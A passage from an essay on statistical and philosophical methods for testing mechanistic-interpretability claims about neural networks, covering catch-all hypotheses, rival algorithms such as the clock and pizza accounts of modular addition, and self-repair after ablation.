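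If the tester runs both tests, she can't simply add the decibans. Good points out that weights add this way only if the results are independent given the hypothesis and also given its negation, and a mixture of rivals rarely meets the second condition. When the network accepts the deep string, counting's share of ¬M rises from 0.6 to 0.81 and resemblance's share falls from 0.3 to 0.10, so she has to use the new shares to calculate the ratio for the swapped string. If the results are independent under each single mechanism, that ratio rises only from 6.4 to 6.7, and two successes bring the probability of M to about 0.72.

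### The limit that the catch-all sets

Suppose the tester found a perfect input, on which neither a counting network nor a resemblance network could possibly do what M predicts. Both named rivals would drop out of the average, leaving only the catch-all's 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The ratio would be 0.9/0.05 = 18, and the probability of M would rise to about 0.82. Making the input still harder for the named rivals would achieve nothing. In general, the ratio cannot exceed

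P(E | M) / [P(catch-all | ¬M) × P(E | catch-all)].

A tester who left out the catch-all hypothesis would divide by zero and conclude from one string of brackets that M was certain. If she includes it, a result that refutes both named rivals gives a likelihood ratio above Royall's threshold of 8 but below his threshold of 32.

She can raise the limit by predicting the result of a test that has many possible outcomes. For example, the earlier claim that the tally stops at ten predicts that the network accepts exactly ten closing brackets after 13 opening ones. Suppose again that this result has probability 0.9 under the claim and that the catch-all has a share of 0.1. If an unlisted mechanism were equally likely to accept any number from 1 to 13, the limit would be 0.9/(0.1 × 1/13), or 117. But the even spread is a guess. An unlisted mechanism could also favor ten, perhaps because few training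 strings were nested more than ten deep.

A rival mechanism that produces the same outputs as M limits the likelihood ratio more strictly than the catch-all does. Suppose that M meant only the running tally, and that the deletion of pairs had a probability of one fifth if M is false. Deletion makes every result exactly as probable as the tally does, so P(E | ¬M) is always at least a fifth of P(E | M), and the ratio can never exceed 5, however many strings the tester tries. With the catch-all, further tests can help if the unlisted mechanisms predict something different from M.

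### Where the likelihoods come from

Sometimes a tester can derive a likelihood from the rival claim. The counting rule accepts every string with equal totals, so a network that followed it perfectly would reject the swapped string with probability 0. Real networks follow their rules imperfectly, so the example uses 0.1 rather than 0.

She can replace the allowance with a measured rate if she has networks whose internals other researchers have examined and found to count. Suppose she runs the swapped string through 40 of them and four reject it. The measured rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to about 24 percent. Even if none of the 40 rejected it, she could not conclude that the rate is zero, because a true rate of 7 percent would produce no rejections in 40 about one time in twenty. Training this many networks is practical for brackets. It usually isn't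 for a large language model, so the measured rates come from smaller models, and she has to judge whether they apply to the large one.

The tester has to judge the rest. According to Good, it can be easier to judge a ratio directly than to judge the two probabilities separately, especially in legal cases, where both may be extremely small. Similarly, the exact text of a language model's long answer has a tiny probability under any mechanism, but a tester may still be able to say that it is about five times as probable under one as under another. Good also suggested splitting the evidence into parts and checking the judgments for consistency. A tester could estimate the odds on M given both results, then estimate the odds given the deep string alone and multiply them by the ratio for the swapped string. If the answers differ, at least one of her estimates is wrong.

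Researchers always have to estimate the likelihood of a result under the catch-all hypothesis by judgment, because they can't derive predictions from an undescribed mechanism or find networks known to run it.

### Reporting a range

Good considered probabilities with upper and lower values more fundamental than single numbers, but he used single numbers for simplicity. A tester can apply this view by giving a range for each uncertain number and calculating how the likelihood ratio changes across that range.

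For the swapped string, if counting networks reject it between 3 and 24 percent of the time, the ratio lies between 9.2 and 4.0. If the tester holds that rate at 10 percent and varies the catch-all's likelihood from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio runs from 9 down to 5. If she also thinks the catch-all's share might be as high as 0.3, the lower end falls to about 2.6. With a prior of 0.20, the probability of M after a success would then lie between about 0.40 and 0.69. A success would therefore make M somewhat more likely than before, and perhaps more likely than not, which is a much more modest conclusion than a ratio of 6.4 reported without a range would suggest.

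She should also report the ratio against each named rival, which here is 9 for both, and say where every likelihood came from. Readers who think the catch-all deserves a larger share can then recalculate the overall ratio. Readers can also apply their own priors, so two people may agree on the ratio and still disagree about M. With a ratio of 6.4, someone who began at 0.05 should end at about 0.25, while someone who began at 0.50 should end at about 0.87.

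### Does "something else" have a likelihood?

The catch-all's 0.5 is the weakest number in the example, and some statisticians would not have assigned it a number. *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints a discussion of this from a 1959 forum. Barnard said that we can never list every hypothesis that might explain some data, so we cannot make their probabilities add up to 1. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, answered that we can always complete the list with "something else". He admitted that the probability of a result given "something else" would be vague, which he called "an unpleasant reality", but he thought the method workable for anyone who could honestly consider "something else" rather improbable. Barnard objected that we do not know, for example, the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else".

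Another Bayesian, Dennis Lindley, preferred to set the unknown hypotheses aside. His probabilities would assume that the truth was among the hypotheses already suggested, and he would add new ones as they turned up. Barnard objected that two such probabilities are not comparable if they depend on different lists. Egon Pearson joked that people start out knowing that the probabilities are conditional and forget it when they reach the answer. A careless summary could easily make the same mistake with a mechanism claim, shortening "95 percent probable, given that the network either counts or tracks nesting" to "95 percent probable".

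Savage gave an example of how a list of hypotheses can hide an assumption. Asking for the melting point of californium assumes that it has one, but the element might turn straight into a gas. Similarly, asking whether a network counts or tracks nesting assumes that it does the same thing with every string, but it might track nesting in short strings and count in long ones.

The difficulty is worse for broad theories. Titelbaum (2024) points out that it is unclear what experimental results would follow from the negation of general relativity. It is a little easier to say what would follow from the negation of a mechanism claim when the task is small and the network can only answer True or False. When a language model gives free-form answers, it is about as hard as it is for relativity, and Savage's condition that "something else" should be improbable is much harder to meet.

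Likelihoodists avoid the problem by comparing only specific hypotheses. In an example of Royall's that Mayo discusses, a new treatment succeeds with nine of 17 patients, and the old treatment had a success rate of about 0.2. A standard test finds strong evidence that the new rate is above 0.2. Royall disagrees, because "above 0.2" includes 0.9, and these data are 22 times more probable at 0.2 than at 0.9. He would compare 0.2 with a specific rate such as 0.5 or 0.8, but not with every rate above 0.2. The philosopher Elliott Sober agrees that a test must set a hypothesis against definite alternatives. A likelihoodist would therefore report that the swapped string favors M by 9 to 1 over counting and by the same ratio over resemblance, and would give no ratio against ¬M.

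That is honest, but most readers want to know whether the network tracks nesting, and a list of pairwise ratios doesn't tell them unless they also have a view about how good the list is.

Mayo agrees with the Bayesians that a claim needs testing against its whole denial, but she makes this possible by narrowing the claim. In her reply to critics who favor Bayes factors, she treats two hypotheses as exhaustive if they cover every value of a quantity within a statistical model. For example, the eclipse measurements could test whether starlight bends by more than the 0.87 arcseconds that Newton's theory allowed. The hypotheses "more than 0.87" and "0.87 or less" cover every possible value. Physicists then had to refute, one at a time, a series of attempts to explain the bending without relativity. Mayo concludes that at any stage the evidence severely warrants only limited aspects of a theory.

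Her approach suits behavioral tests well up to a point. Testers can severely test the claim that the network rejects more than half of all swapped strings without considering unlisted mechanisms. They can then refute counting, and after that resemblance. But to conclude that the network tracks nesting, they must eventually decide whether they have refuted enough rivals, which is again a judgment about the catch-all, made without a number. For mechanism claims, a rough number with a wide range seems better than none, because readers can then see how much of the conclusion depends on that judgment.

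### Does the testing procedure matter?

Bayesians and likelihoodists generally accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihoods contain all the evidence the observed data provide about the hypotheses. Error statisticians such as Mayo reject it and also consider what the procedure would have done had the data come out differently.

The standard example is a researcher who keeps collecting data until she gets a significant result. Mayo gives the figures for a test that should wrongly reject a true hypothesis 5 percent of the time. If the researcher checks after every observation and stops as soon as the result is significant, her chance of a wrong rejection is about 19 percent within 10 observations, 32 percent within 50 and 53 percent within 1,000. If she sets no limit on the number of observations, she is certain to get a significant result eventually. Error statisticians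 conclude that the stopping rule makes the test unreliable, while Bayesians draw the same inference from the data with or without it. The rule multiplies the probability of the data by the same constant under every hypothesis, so the constant cancels from the likelihood ratio.

The dispute matters for tests through an API, where a tester can easily keep running trials. Savage's partial defense was that if a tester names two specific hypotheses in advance, the chance of getting a ratio above r in favor of the false one is less than 1/r. This follows because the expected ratio in favor of a false hypothesis is exactly 1, a result Good credits to Turing. If ratios of 32 turned up more than one time in 32, the average would exceed 1. So if the network counts, a tester who compares nesting with counting has at most about a 3 percent chance of finding what Royall calls "strong" evidence for nesting.

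Mayo replies that the protection weakens as the number of hypotheses grows. If a tester compares counting with ten false rivals and reports whichever does best, the bound on the risk of misleading evidence rises from one in 32 to ten in 32. A Bayesian who fixes all the rivals and their shares beforehand keeps the 1/r bound for M against the whole mixture, but it holds only on average over the rivals, and the risk can be much higher for a rival with a small share.

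Royall accepted an odd consequence of the law of likelihood. Suppose someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. This result has a probability of 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the deck is normal, so the evidence favors the trick deck by 52 to 1. Any other card would have favored a different trick deck just as strongly. Royall said that people may still doubt that the deck is a trick one, because the evidence was not strong enough to overcome their prior beliefs, but that their doubt does not make the evidence weak. He thought that calling it weak confuses evidence with belief. Mayo objects that the procedure was certain to favor some trick deck even if the deck was normal, so the trick-deck hypothesis has passed no test.

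A similar explanation can be constructed for any network. Suppose M gave each of ten results a probability of 0.9, and all ten came out as predicted. Someone can propose that the network contains a table of exactly those ten answers. This hypothesis gives the results a probability of 1, whereas M gave them a joint probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the likelihood ratio favors the table by almost 3 to 1.

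Averaging over rivals handles both cases, as long as the tester sets the shares before looking. If the tester divides the trick-deck hypothesis evenly among the 52 possible trick decks, it gives the ace of diamonds a probability of 1/52, the same as the normal deck does, so the ratio is 1. Likewise, only one of the 1,024 possible tables of ten yes-or-no answers fits. Mayo worries about testers who look first. An explanation built around the data can be very convincing, and someone who has just thought of one will find it hard to give it the low prior it would have had the day before. Mayo also thinks priors miss the point, because the problem was with the test, not with how believable the hypothesis is.

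Dethier, writing about the related dispute over base rates, finds that Mayo's arguments are no more decisive than her opponents' and are unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share her outlook. A tester doesn't have to settle the dispute before proceeding. Mayo recommends reporting severity alongside the Bayes factor, which is practical for small networks. The tester can state her stopping rule, run the whole procedure on networks that count, and report how often it gives a ratio at least as high as the one she obtained.

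## How to list the rival mechanisms

The tester in the bracket example could calculate a likelihood ratio only because she had thought of counting and resemblance. If she had missed the counting rule and kept her other numbers in proportion, the deep string would have given a ratio of about 3.3 instead of 1.5. She could not have detected the omission from the arithmetic, so she has to search for rivals before calculating.

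### Starting with several hypotheses

The geologist Chamberlin, in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), thought that researchers grow attached to an original explanation as soon as it seems satisfactory, much as a parent is attached to a child. They then dwell on the facts that suit the theory and neglect the others without noticing. Calling the theory provisional doesn't prevent this, because they are still fond of it.

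Chamberlin's remedy was to think of every reasonable explanation at the outset and treat them all as one's own. He thought this also helped with phenomena that have several causes. For example, geologists were arguing over whether rivers, glaciers or a sagging crust had made the basins of the Great Lakes. Chamberlin believed that all three had contributed and that the task was to work out how much each had done.

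A network can also combine mechanisms, so a list of rivals needs to include combinations. For example, the bracket network might track nesting only in short strings.

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned Chamberlin's idea into a routine: list alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment that will exclude at least one of them whatever the result, run it cleanly, and repeat with those that remain. He credited this routine with the rapid progress of molecular biology and particle physics. In the Cambridge laboratory where Francis Crick worked, the blackboards would show a new result, two or three explanations of it or a list of what the experimenter might have done wrong, and experiments that could narrow the possibilities. Listing possible mistakes is a good habit in behavioral testing too, since a faulty scoring script can produce a striking result on its own.

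A later article, *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, reports that critics attacked Platt for idealizing his favorite fields and for weaknesses in his history and philosophy. His examples also differ in whether the list of rivals is certain to be complete. Physicists asked whether certain particle reactions conserve mirror symmetry, and the answer had to be yes or no, so excluding one answer established the other. But Platt also quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a conference in 1958 that cells could make proteins in only about five ways, "not 50". Excluding four of these would establish the fifth only if there were no other possibilities.

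### When the truth is not on the list

The physicist Pierre Duhem made this objection long before Szilard spoke. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes, he argued that an experiment refuting the theory that light is a swarm of particles would not prove that light is a wave, because light might be something else. Earlier still, John Stuart Mill thought there were probably a thousand more hypotheses that human minds are not equipped to conceive.

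The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), turned the worry into an argument against inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should believe whichever hypothesis explains the evidence best. We can apply the rule only to hypotheses that someone has proposed, so the winner "may well be the best of a bad lot". Believing the winner means thinking it more likely true than not, which requires already thinking that the truth is more likely to be on the list than off it. In the bracket example, the catch-all must have a probability below one half before anyone can reasonably believe the best mechanism on the list.

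One of the three replies van Fraassen considers is that evolution has given us a talent for thinking of true hypotheses. He answers that natural selection favored our ancestors for past success, which is no evidence about our new theories. His answer is even stronger for networks, because our ancestors never had to guess how one works, and human intuition can fail badly, as it did with the network that adds using Fourier transforms.

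Van Fraassen argues that even when we have to act on one of the hypotheses we have, we don't have to believe it. A walker trapped on a mountain may jump a crevasse because staying overnight would almost certainly kill her, without believing she will probably get across. Similarly, a company may have to plan around the most likely mechanism on its list while thinking the list is probably incomplete.

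The remaining reply is that good explanations are at least more likely to be true. Van Fraassen answers that our best theory belongs to a large class of theories that explain the evidence equally well, most of which are false, so we should expect it to be false too. He thinks he knows what is wrong with this argument, but maintains that people who accept inference to the best explanation have no answer to it.

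He has a better argument against giving a hypothesis extra probability for explaining a result well. In it, Peter tosses an object whose probability of landing ace up could be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and he thinks all ten values equally likely. After four aces in a row, Bayes' rule gives a fifth ace a probability of 0.87. Peter raises this to 0.90 because he follows a rule of adding probability for good explanations. Before the first toss, a friend who knows about the rule sells him three bets for $1,371.72, a price Peter considers fair. If the first four tosses are not all aces, the bets pay him $1,300. If they are, he collects $300 and sells one bet back for $1,000, which he considers fair given his new probability. He loses $71.72 either way. A tester who has multiplied her odds by the likelihood ratio should therefore not raise them further for a mechanism that explains the result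 well.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford uses history to support the worry about incomplete lists. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence supported equally well, and that today's scientists are probably doing the same. As Dellsén explains in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Stanford is not interested in rivals that a recipe can produce for any theory, such as the one Anderson built for mental images. If Stanford is right, eliminating all the known rivals to a theory doesn't show that it is true. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* objects that science might suffer if everyone accepted this conclusion, partly because it is unclear which fields the problem affects.

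Stanford accepts that elimination works in ordinary life, where people can usually think of all the relevant possibilities. Small networks should be closer to ordinary life than to fundamental physics, but even for them, lists of rival mechanisms have been incomplete. Some of the bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained followed a third rule that the researchers had not expected.

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, thinks that van Fraassen refutes only careless versions of inference to the best explanation. On Davey's version, a researcher may infer the best explanation only after she has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* argues that the best-known defenses of the original rule fail and also recommends revising it. Davey's condition is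 sensible for a tester because she can survey the mechanisms that a competent person would find by looking, even though she can't survey every possible one.

### Where to look

Suppose a language model adds three-digit numbers correctly, and a team claims that the model carries digits as schoolchildren do. A tester can look for rival mechanisms in six places.

| Source of the rival | How the model could get the sums right |
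|---|---|
| Word and topic frequency | It favors numbers that are common in its training text, and the test sums happen to have common totals |
| Memorized cases | The training text contained these sums with their answers |
| Surface cues in the prompt | The worked examples in the prompt give the pattern of the answers away |
| A different algorithm | One process estimates the size of the total, another finds its last digit, and the network combines them |
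| The same algorithm in other components | It carries digits, but with different attention heads from those the team named |
| Software around the model | A hidden prompt tells it to work step by step, or another program passes the sum to a calculator |

The different algorithm in the table is a real example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers in roughly this way. Their finding also gives Chamberlin's point some support, because neither process alone would produce the right answer.

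Frequency, memorization and surface cues are the easiest rivals to find because the tester can look for signs of them in the test itself. The tester can check whether the correct answers are common words or numbers, whether the questions appear on the web, and whether someone could guess the answers from the format of the prompt. These mechanisms also tend to fail on unfamiliar questions, so new questions can help detect them.

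A rival that uses a different algorithm is harder to find because it may succeed on every question. Before testing, the tester can ask people who haven't heard the claim to write down every method they know for solving the task, including ones that would be very laborious for a person. A rival that uses the same algorithm with different components will usually give the same outputs, so listing such rivals would not help her test the claim. She should drop the components from the claim instead.

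Software around the model is a different kind of rival because the output then comes from a larger system than the network. A search tool can supply a fact the network never learned, and a filter can replace the network's answer. The answers the tester sees could therefore contradict the team's claim even if it is true of the network, or match the claim even if it is false.

### Rival algorithms for the same task

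Modular addition shows how a second algorithm can go unnoticed. Researchers first worked out how a small transformer does it by means of what they later called the clock algorithm. To add a and b modulo p, the network puts each number on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/p. It multiplies the coordinates in a way that adds the two angles, and gives every possible answer c the score

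cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks do something else. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The direction of the midpoint from the center depends only on the sum a + b, but its distance from the center depends on how far apart the two points were. The scores become

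|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The correct answer still has the highest score unless the points lie exactly opposite each other. In that case, their midpoint is the center of the circle and all the scores are zero. Networks avoid this by using several circles with different values of w. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned, and that some networks ran more than one in parallel.

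Two algorithms for the same function can sometimes be told apart if the API returns probabilities as well as text. A tester couldn't tell the clock from the pizza by their answers alone, but might by their probabilities. On a single circle, the extra factor in the pizza formula is 0.71 when the two points are 90 degrees apart and 0.09 when they are 170 degrees apart. A pizza network's preference for the correct answer should therefore weaken for some pairs of numbers, whereas a clock network's should not.

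It is still unclear whether the clock and the pizza are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the apparently different solutions are versions of a single, more abstract procedure related to the Chinese remainder theorem. If they are right, the clock and the pizza are one mechanism at that level of description and two at a more detailed level. A tester can avoid this question by grouping the mechanisms on her list by what they predict.

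Researchers disagreed more sharply about networks that combine elements of a group, such as the set of all ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the one that results from doing them in turn. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

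Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained to combine rearrangements of five or six objects and concluded that the networks use cosets. A coset is a kind of subset of the rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to fourth place. If one rearrangement moves an object from first to fourth and the next moves whatever is fourth to second, the combination moves the object from first to second. With enough facts of this kind, a network can identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

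In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then found structure that both accounts had missed and offered a description that unifies the two. They tested this description by turning it into a mathematical proof about each network's accuracy. For 45 percent of the networks they trained, the proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

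The networks were tiny and all these researchers could see every weight, but Stanford's pattern still appeared. The evidence for the first account of group multiplication looked good until somebody thought of another one.

### How many explanations fit one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the problem in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They looked for explanations made of logic gates, simple rules such as AND and OR that take true-or-false values and return one.

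They searched in two ways that mirror common practice in the field. In one search, they listed the possible circuits, ran each one without the rest of the network, and kept the 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its actual activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

In the other search, they began with two formulas for XOR, "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A". For each formula, they looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate values. They tested each candidate by copying the activity of those neurons from one run into another and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect placements, meaning that the output changed as predicted for every pair of inputs. These included some for each formula, so two incompatible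 algorithms passed the standard test in the same network.

These counts include many explanations that hardly differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. The first two differ only in what the last neuron would do if both of its inputs were off, which never happens when the network runs. Few people would call such explanations serious rivals. But the two XOR formulas describe different steps, so finding both in one network is harder to dismiss.

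Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer on a range of simple logical functions. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and under 2 percent had exactly one placement of a formula. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

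They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. The researchers acknowledge that none of these networks resembles a large language model and that the problem might shrink at that scale, but they think anyone who expects it to shrink should show why.

For the other XOR network, an internal test still eliminated most of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas that all compute XOR, and only four had any placement that passed. A behavioral test could not have eliminated any of the 56, so a tester without the weights should list them all as one mechanism.

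### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues claim that when someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku about a person, features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default, and that other features suppress them if the name seems familiar. People can partly test this claim from outside the model. The model said Michael Jordan played basketball but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, whom the researchers had invented. When they artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

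This mechanism would explain some confabulation, in which a model gives false answers as if they were true. A familiar name can switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous one that he did not write.

An outsider might test the claim by predicting that the model confabulates more about famous names than about invented ones. Before she tries it, she should go through the six sources:

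- **Frequency.** The model may have no separate check for familiarity. It may answer whenever the name and the topic often appeared together in its training text.
- **Memorized cases.** Its training may have included example refusals and answers for particular people, and it may copy the example with the most similar name.
- **Surface cues.** It may answer when the wording implies that the person is well known, or when the name merely looks like a celebrity's.
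- **A different algorithm.** It may look for the answer first and decline if no answer stands out, however familiar the name is.
- **Other components.** The same check for familiarity may use different features from those the researchers found.
- **Software.** A search tool may look the person up, or a hidden prompt may tell the model to decline when unsure.

The model might also use an algorithm that is easy to miss, answering by default and declining when a name seems unfamiliar. It would then treat every name exactly as the published mechanism does. Questions about names can't show which default the model has, so they can test only the broader claim that the name's familiarity decides whether the model answers. That claim covers both defaults, whichever components implement them.

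The table below assumes she asks for a detail few texts mention, such as the person's first school. The last column gives illustrative probabilities that the model confabulates more about famous names than about invented ones.

| Mechanism | Famous name | Obscure real name | Invented name | Probability of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: familiarity of the name | Answers, often falsely | Usually declines | Declines | 0.95 |
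| Frequency of name and topic together | Answers, often falsely, on the person's usual topics | Answers occasionally | Declines | 0.90 |
| Copying memorized examples | Usually answers | Does whatever it learned for the most similar name | Does whatever it learned for the most similar name | 0.80 |
| Surface cues | Answers if the wording implies fame | Answers if the wording implies fame | Answers if the wording implies fame | 0.50 |
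| Strength of the best answer | Declines unless an answer stands out, rightly or wrongly | Declines, except on the few facts it knows | Declines | 0.70 |
| Search tool | Answers, mostly correctly | Answers correctly if a page has the detail | Declines | 0.40 |
| Catch-all | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 0.50 |

Suppose she assigns shares of 0.25 each to frequency and answer strength, 0.10 each to memorized examples, surface cues and the search tool, and 0.20 to the catch-all. The average probability of the result if the claim is false is then 0.67, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.67, or about 1.4. A success would raise the claim's probability from 0.30 to about 0.38. If frequency were the only rival, the ratio would be less than 1.1.

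The prediction is weak because most of the mechanisms imply the same results for the two extremes it compares. On almost any account, a model can produce more claims, true or false, about famous people than about anyone else. Predictions about a single column can distinguish the mechanisms better. For example, the claim implies that the model will attempt rare details about famous people, where a model that first looks for a strong answer would often decline. The experiment on Batkin is also better evidence than the comparison of famous and invented names, because it changed the supposed cause and kept the question the same, although outsiders can't repeat it.

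### When to stop

Anyone can split a mechanism into finer variants, so the list could grow indefinitely. Splitting is pointless if the variants predict the same results for the planned tests. For example, a model with the hidden prompt "decline when unsure" probably answers much like one that learned to do so, and one entry can cover both until the tester has a test that might distinguish them.

Rivals with small shares matter more when a prediction is risky. Adding a rival with a share of 2 percent can change the average likelihood by at most 0.02. For the prediction about famous names, that could lower the ratio only from 1.42 to 1.38. But if the average likelihood was 0.05 and the result had a probability of 0.9 under the claim, the same rival could lower the ratio from 18 to about 13. So a tester who hopes for a large ratio needs a longer list of rivals.

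She also has to decide how much an unsuccessful search for more rivals should reassure her. Dellsén gives a formula for the general question of when failing to find something is evidence that it does not exist. Let A be the statement that no serious rival is missing from the list, and F the statement that the search finds a missing one. Then

P(A | ¬F) = 1 / [1 + (1 − P(F | ¬A)) × (1/P(A) − 1)].

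The result depends only on A's prior probability and the chance that the search would find a missing rival if one existed. Suppose A starts at 0.4. If the tester thinks for an afternoon and has a 20 percent chance of finding a missing rival, an empty search raises A only to 0.45. If several groups search hard and have an 80 percent chance, an empty search raises A to 0.77. The chance that the true mechanism is missing is then at most 0.23, provided researchers would take that mechanism seriously if someone proposed it. In the familiar-name example, where the claim starts at 0.30, this would limit the catch-all to about a third of the remaining 0.70.

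Dellsén suggests judging the search for rivals by how long a theory has been accepted and by what sort of scientific community works with it. New claims about closed models do badly on both counts, because they are often only months old and most of the people who might think of a rival have never seen the model's internals.

A method that Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing gives a rough check on whether a list of rivals is complete. It estimates the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a new species by dividing the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of animals caught. Suppose eight colleagues separately write down rivals, making 40 suggestions in all, and six of the rivals appear on only one person's list. The chance that the next suggestion would be new is about 6/40, or 15 percent, so the tester should probably keep asking. But this is not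 the chance that the true mechanism is missing from the list, and colleagues who have read the same papers will tend to miss the same rivals.

There is no good general figure for the catch-all's share of the probability that the claim is false. Researchers have found new mechanisms in modular addition, group multiplication and bracket matching, but people write about such cases because they found something new, so the sample is biased. A share of 0.1 to 0.3 seems reasonable for a well-studied task in a small network, while 0.2 to 0.5 is easier to defend for a language model that answers freely. The choice has a large effect on strong results. If a yes-or-no result has a probability of 0.9 under the claim and 0.5 under the catch-all, raising the catch-all's share from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the highest possible likelihood ratio from 9 to 3.6.

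## The assumptions that connect a mechanism to behavior

Even a tester with a good list of rival explanations may be wrong about what her own claim predicts. Suppose a team claims that the bracket network rejects badly nested strings because one attention head picks out the positions that break the nesting rule. This claim predicts that the network will reject `())(` only if the team also assumes something about how later parts of the network use the head's output, because the head only passes information to those parts and the answer depends on what they do with it.

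### Duhem's problem

Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics. His *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1954), a translation of work from the early 1900s, argues that a physicist never tests one hypothesis by itself, only a group of them. When a prediction fails, she learns that at least one of them is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in *Five Duhemian Theses*, 1975).

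Let M be the mechanism claim and A₁, A₂ and so on the auxiliary assumptions. If M and the assumptions together imply the result E, and E doesn't happen, then at least one of them is false, but not necessarily M.

When a prediction fails, the error may be in the theory or in an assumption used with it, and astronomers have seen both. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. They also looked for an unseen planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but there was none, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

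In *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, Gillies considers this thesis perhaps Duhem's most important contribution to the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem holist underdetermination and distinguishes it from contrastive underdetermination, in which rival theories fit the same evidence. Anyone testing a mechanism claim faces both kinds of underdetermination.

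A failed prediction leaves open which assumption is at fault, but the tester may have good independent reasons to trust most of them. Joy (1979) makes this point in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* to dispute the inference, which some readers drew from Duhem's argument, that a scientist can save any hypothesis by changing something else.

### What the tester assumes about the rest of the network

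The tester usually needs three assumptions. One is that the network uses the component on the test inputs. A head could mark the right positions in every string but have no effect on the later layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case from human vision. Researchers can read the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

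She also assumes that nothing compensates for the component, which matters most when she predicts a failure. If she expects the network to fail on strings that the head can't handle, a second head that does the same job on those strings will make her prediction wrong, even if the team was right about the first head.

Finally, she assumes that the component works the same way on new inputs. The bracket network's training data contained no strings like `())(`. If the team observed the head only on ordinary strings, they have no direct evidence about what the head does with `())(`.

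### Networks that compensate for damage

Researchers have studied compensation mostly by ablating components. The best-known case is in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write that name to the output. Researchers measure the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" as the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities.

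*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this difference is normally 2.57 and that ablating all three name movers changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that compensation is not peculiar to this task. They measured each head's direct effect, which is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced that output with what the head produces on unrelated text. If no other part of the model reacted, the logit should change by as much as the direct effect did, so they defined

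self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. In tests on several model families with ordinary training text, models self-repaired after the removal of many later-layer heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted how much removal hurt the model's performance, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

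Some of this apparent repair is just a side effect of how language models rescale their internal activity before producing an output. Ablating a head tends to shrink the total activity, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

Self-repair also occurs because later neurons often subtract part of what an earlier head adds. If the head adds x to a logit and the neurons subtract 0.7x, ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already found two heads in GPT-2 Small that subtract in this way, and together they explained 39 percent of the self-repair after ablation of the name movers.

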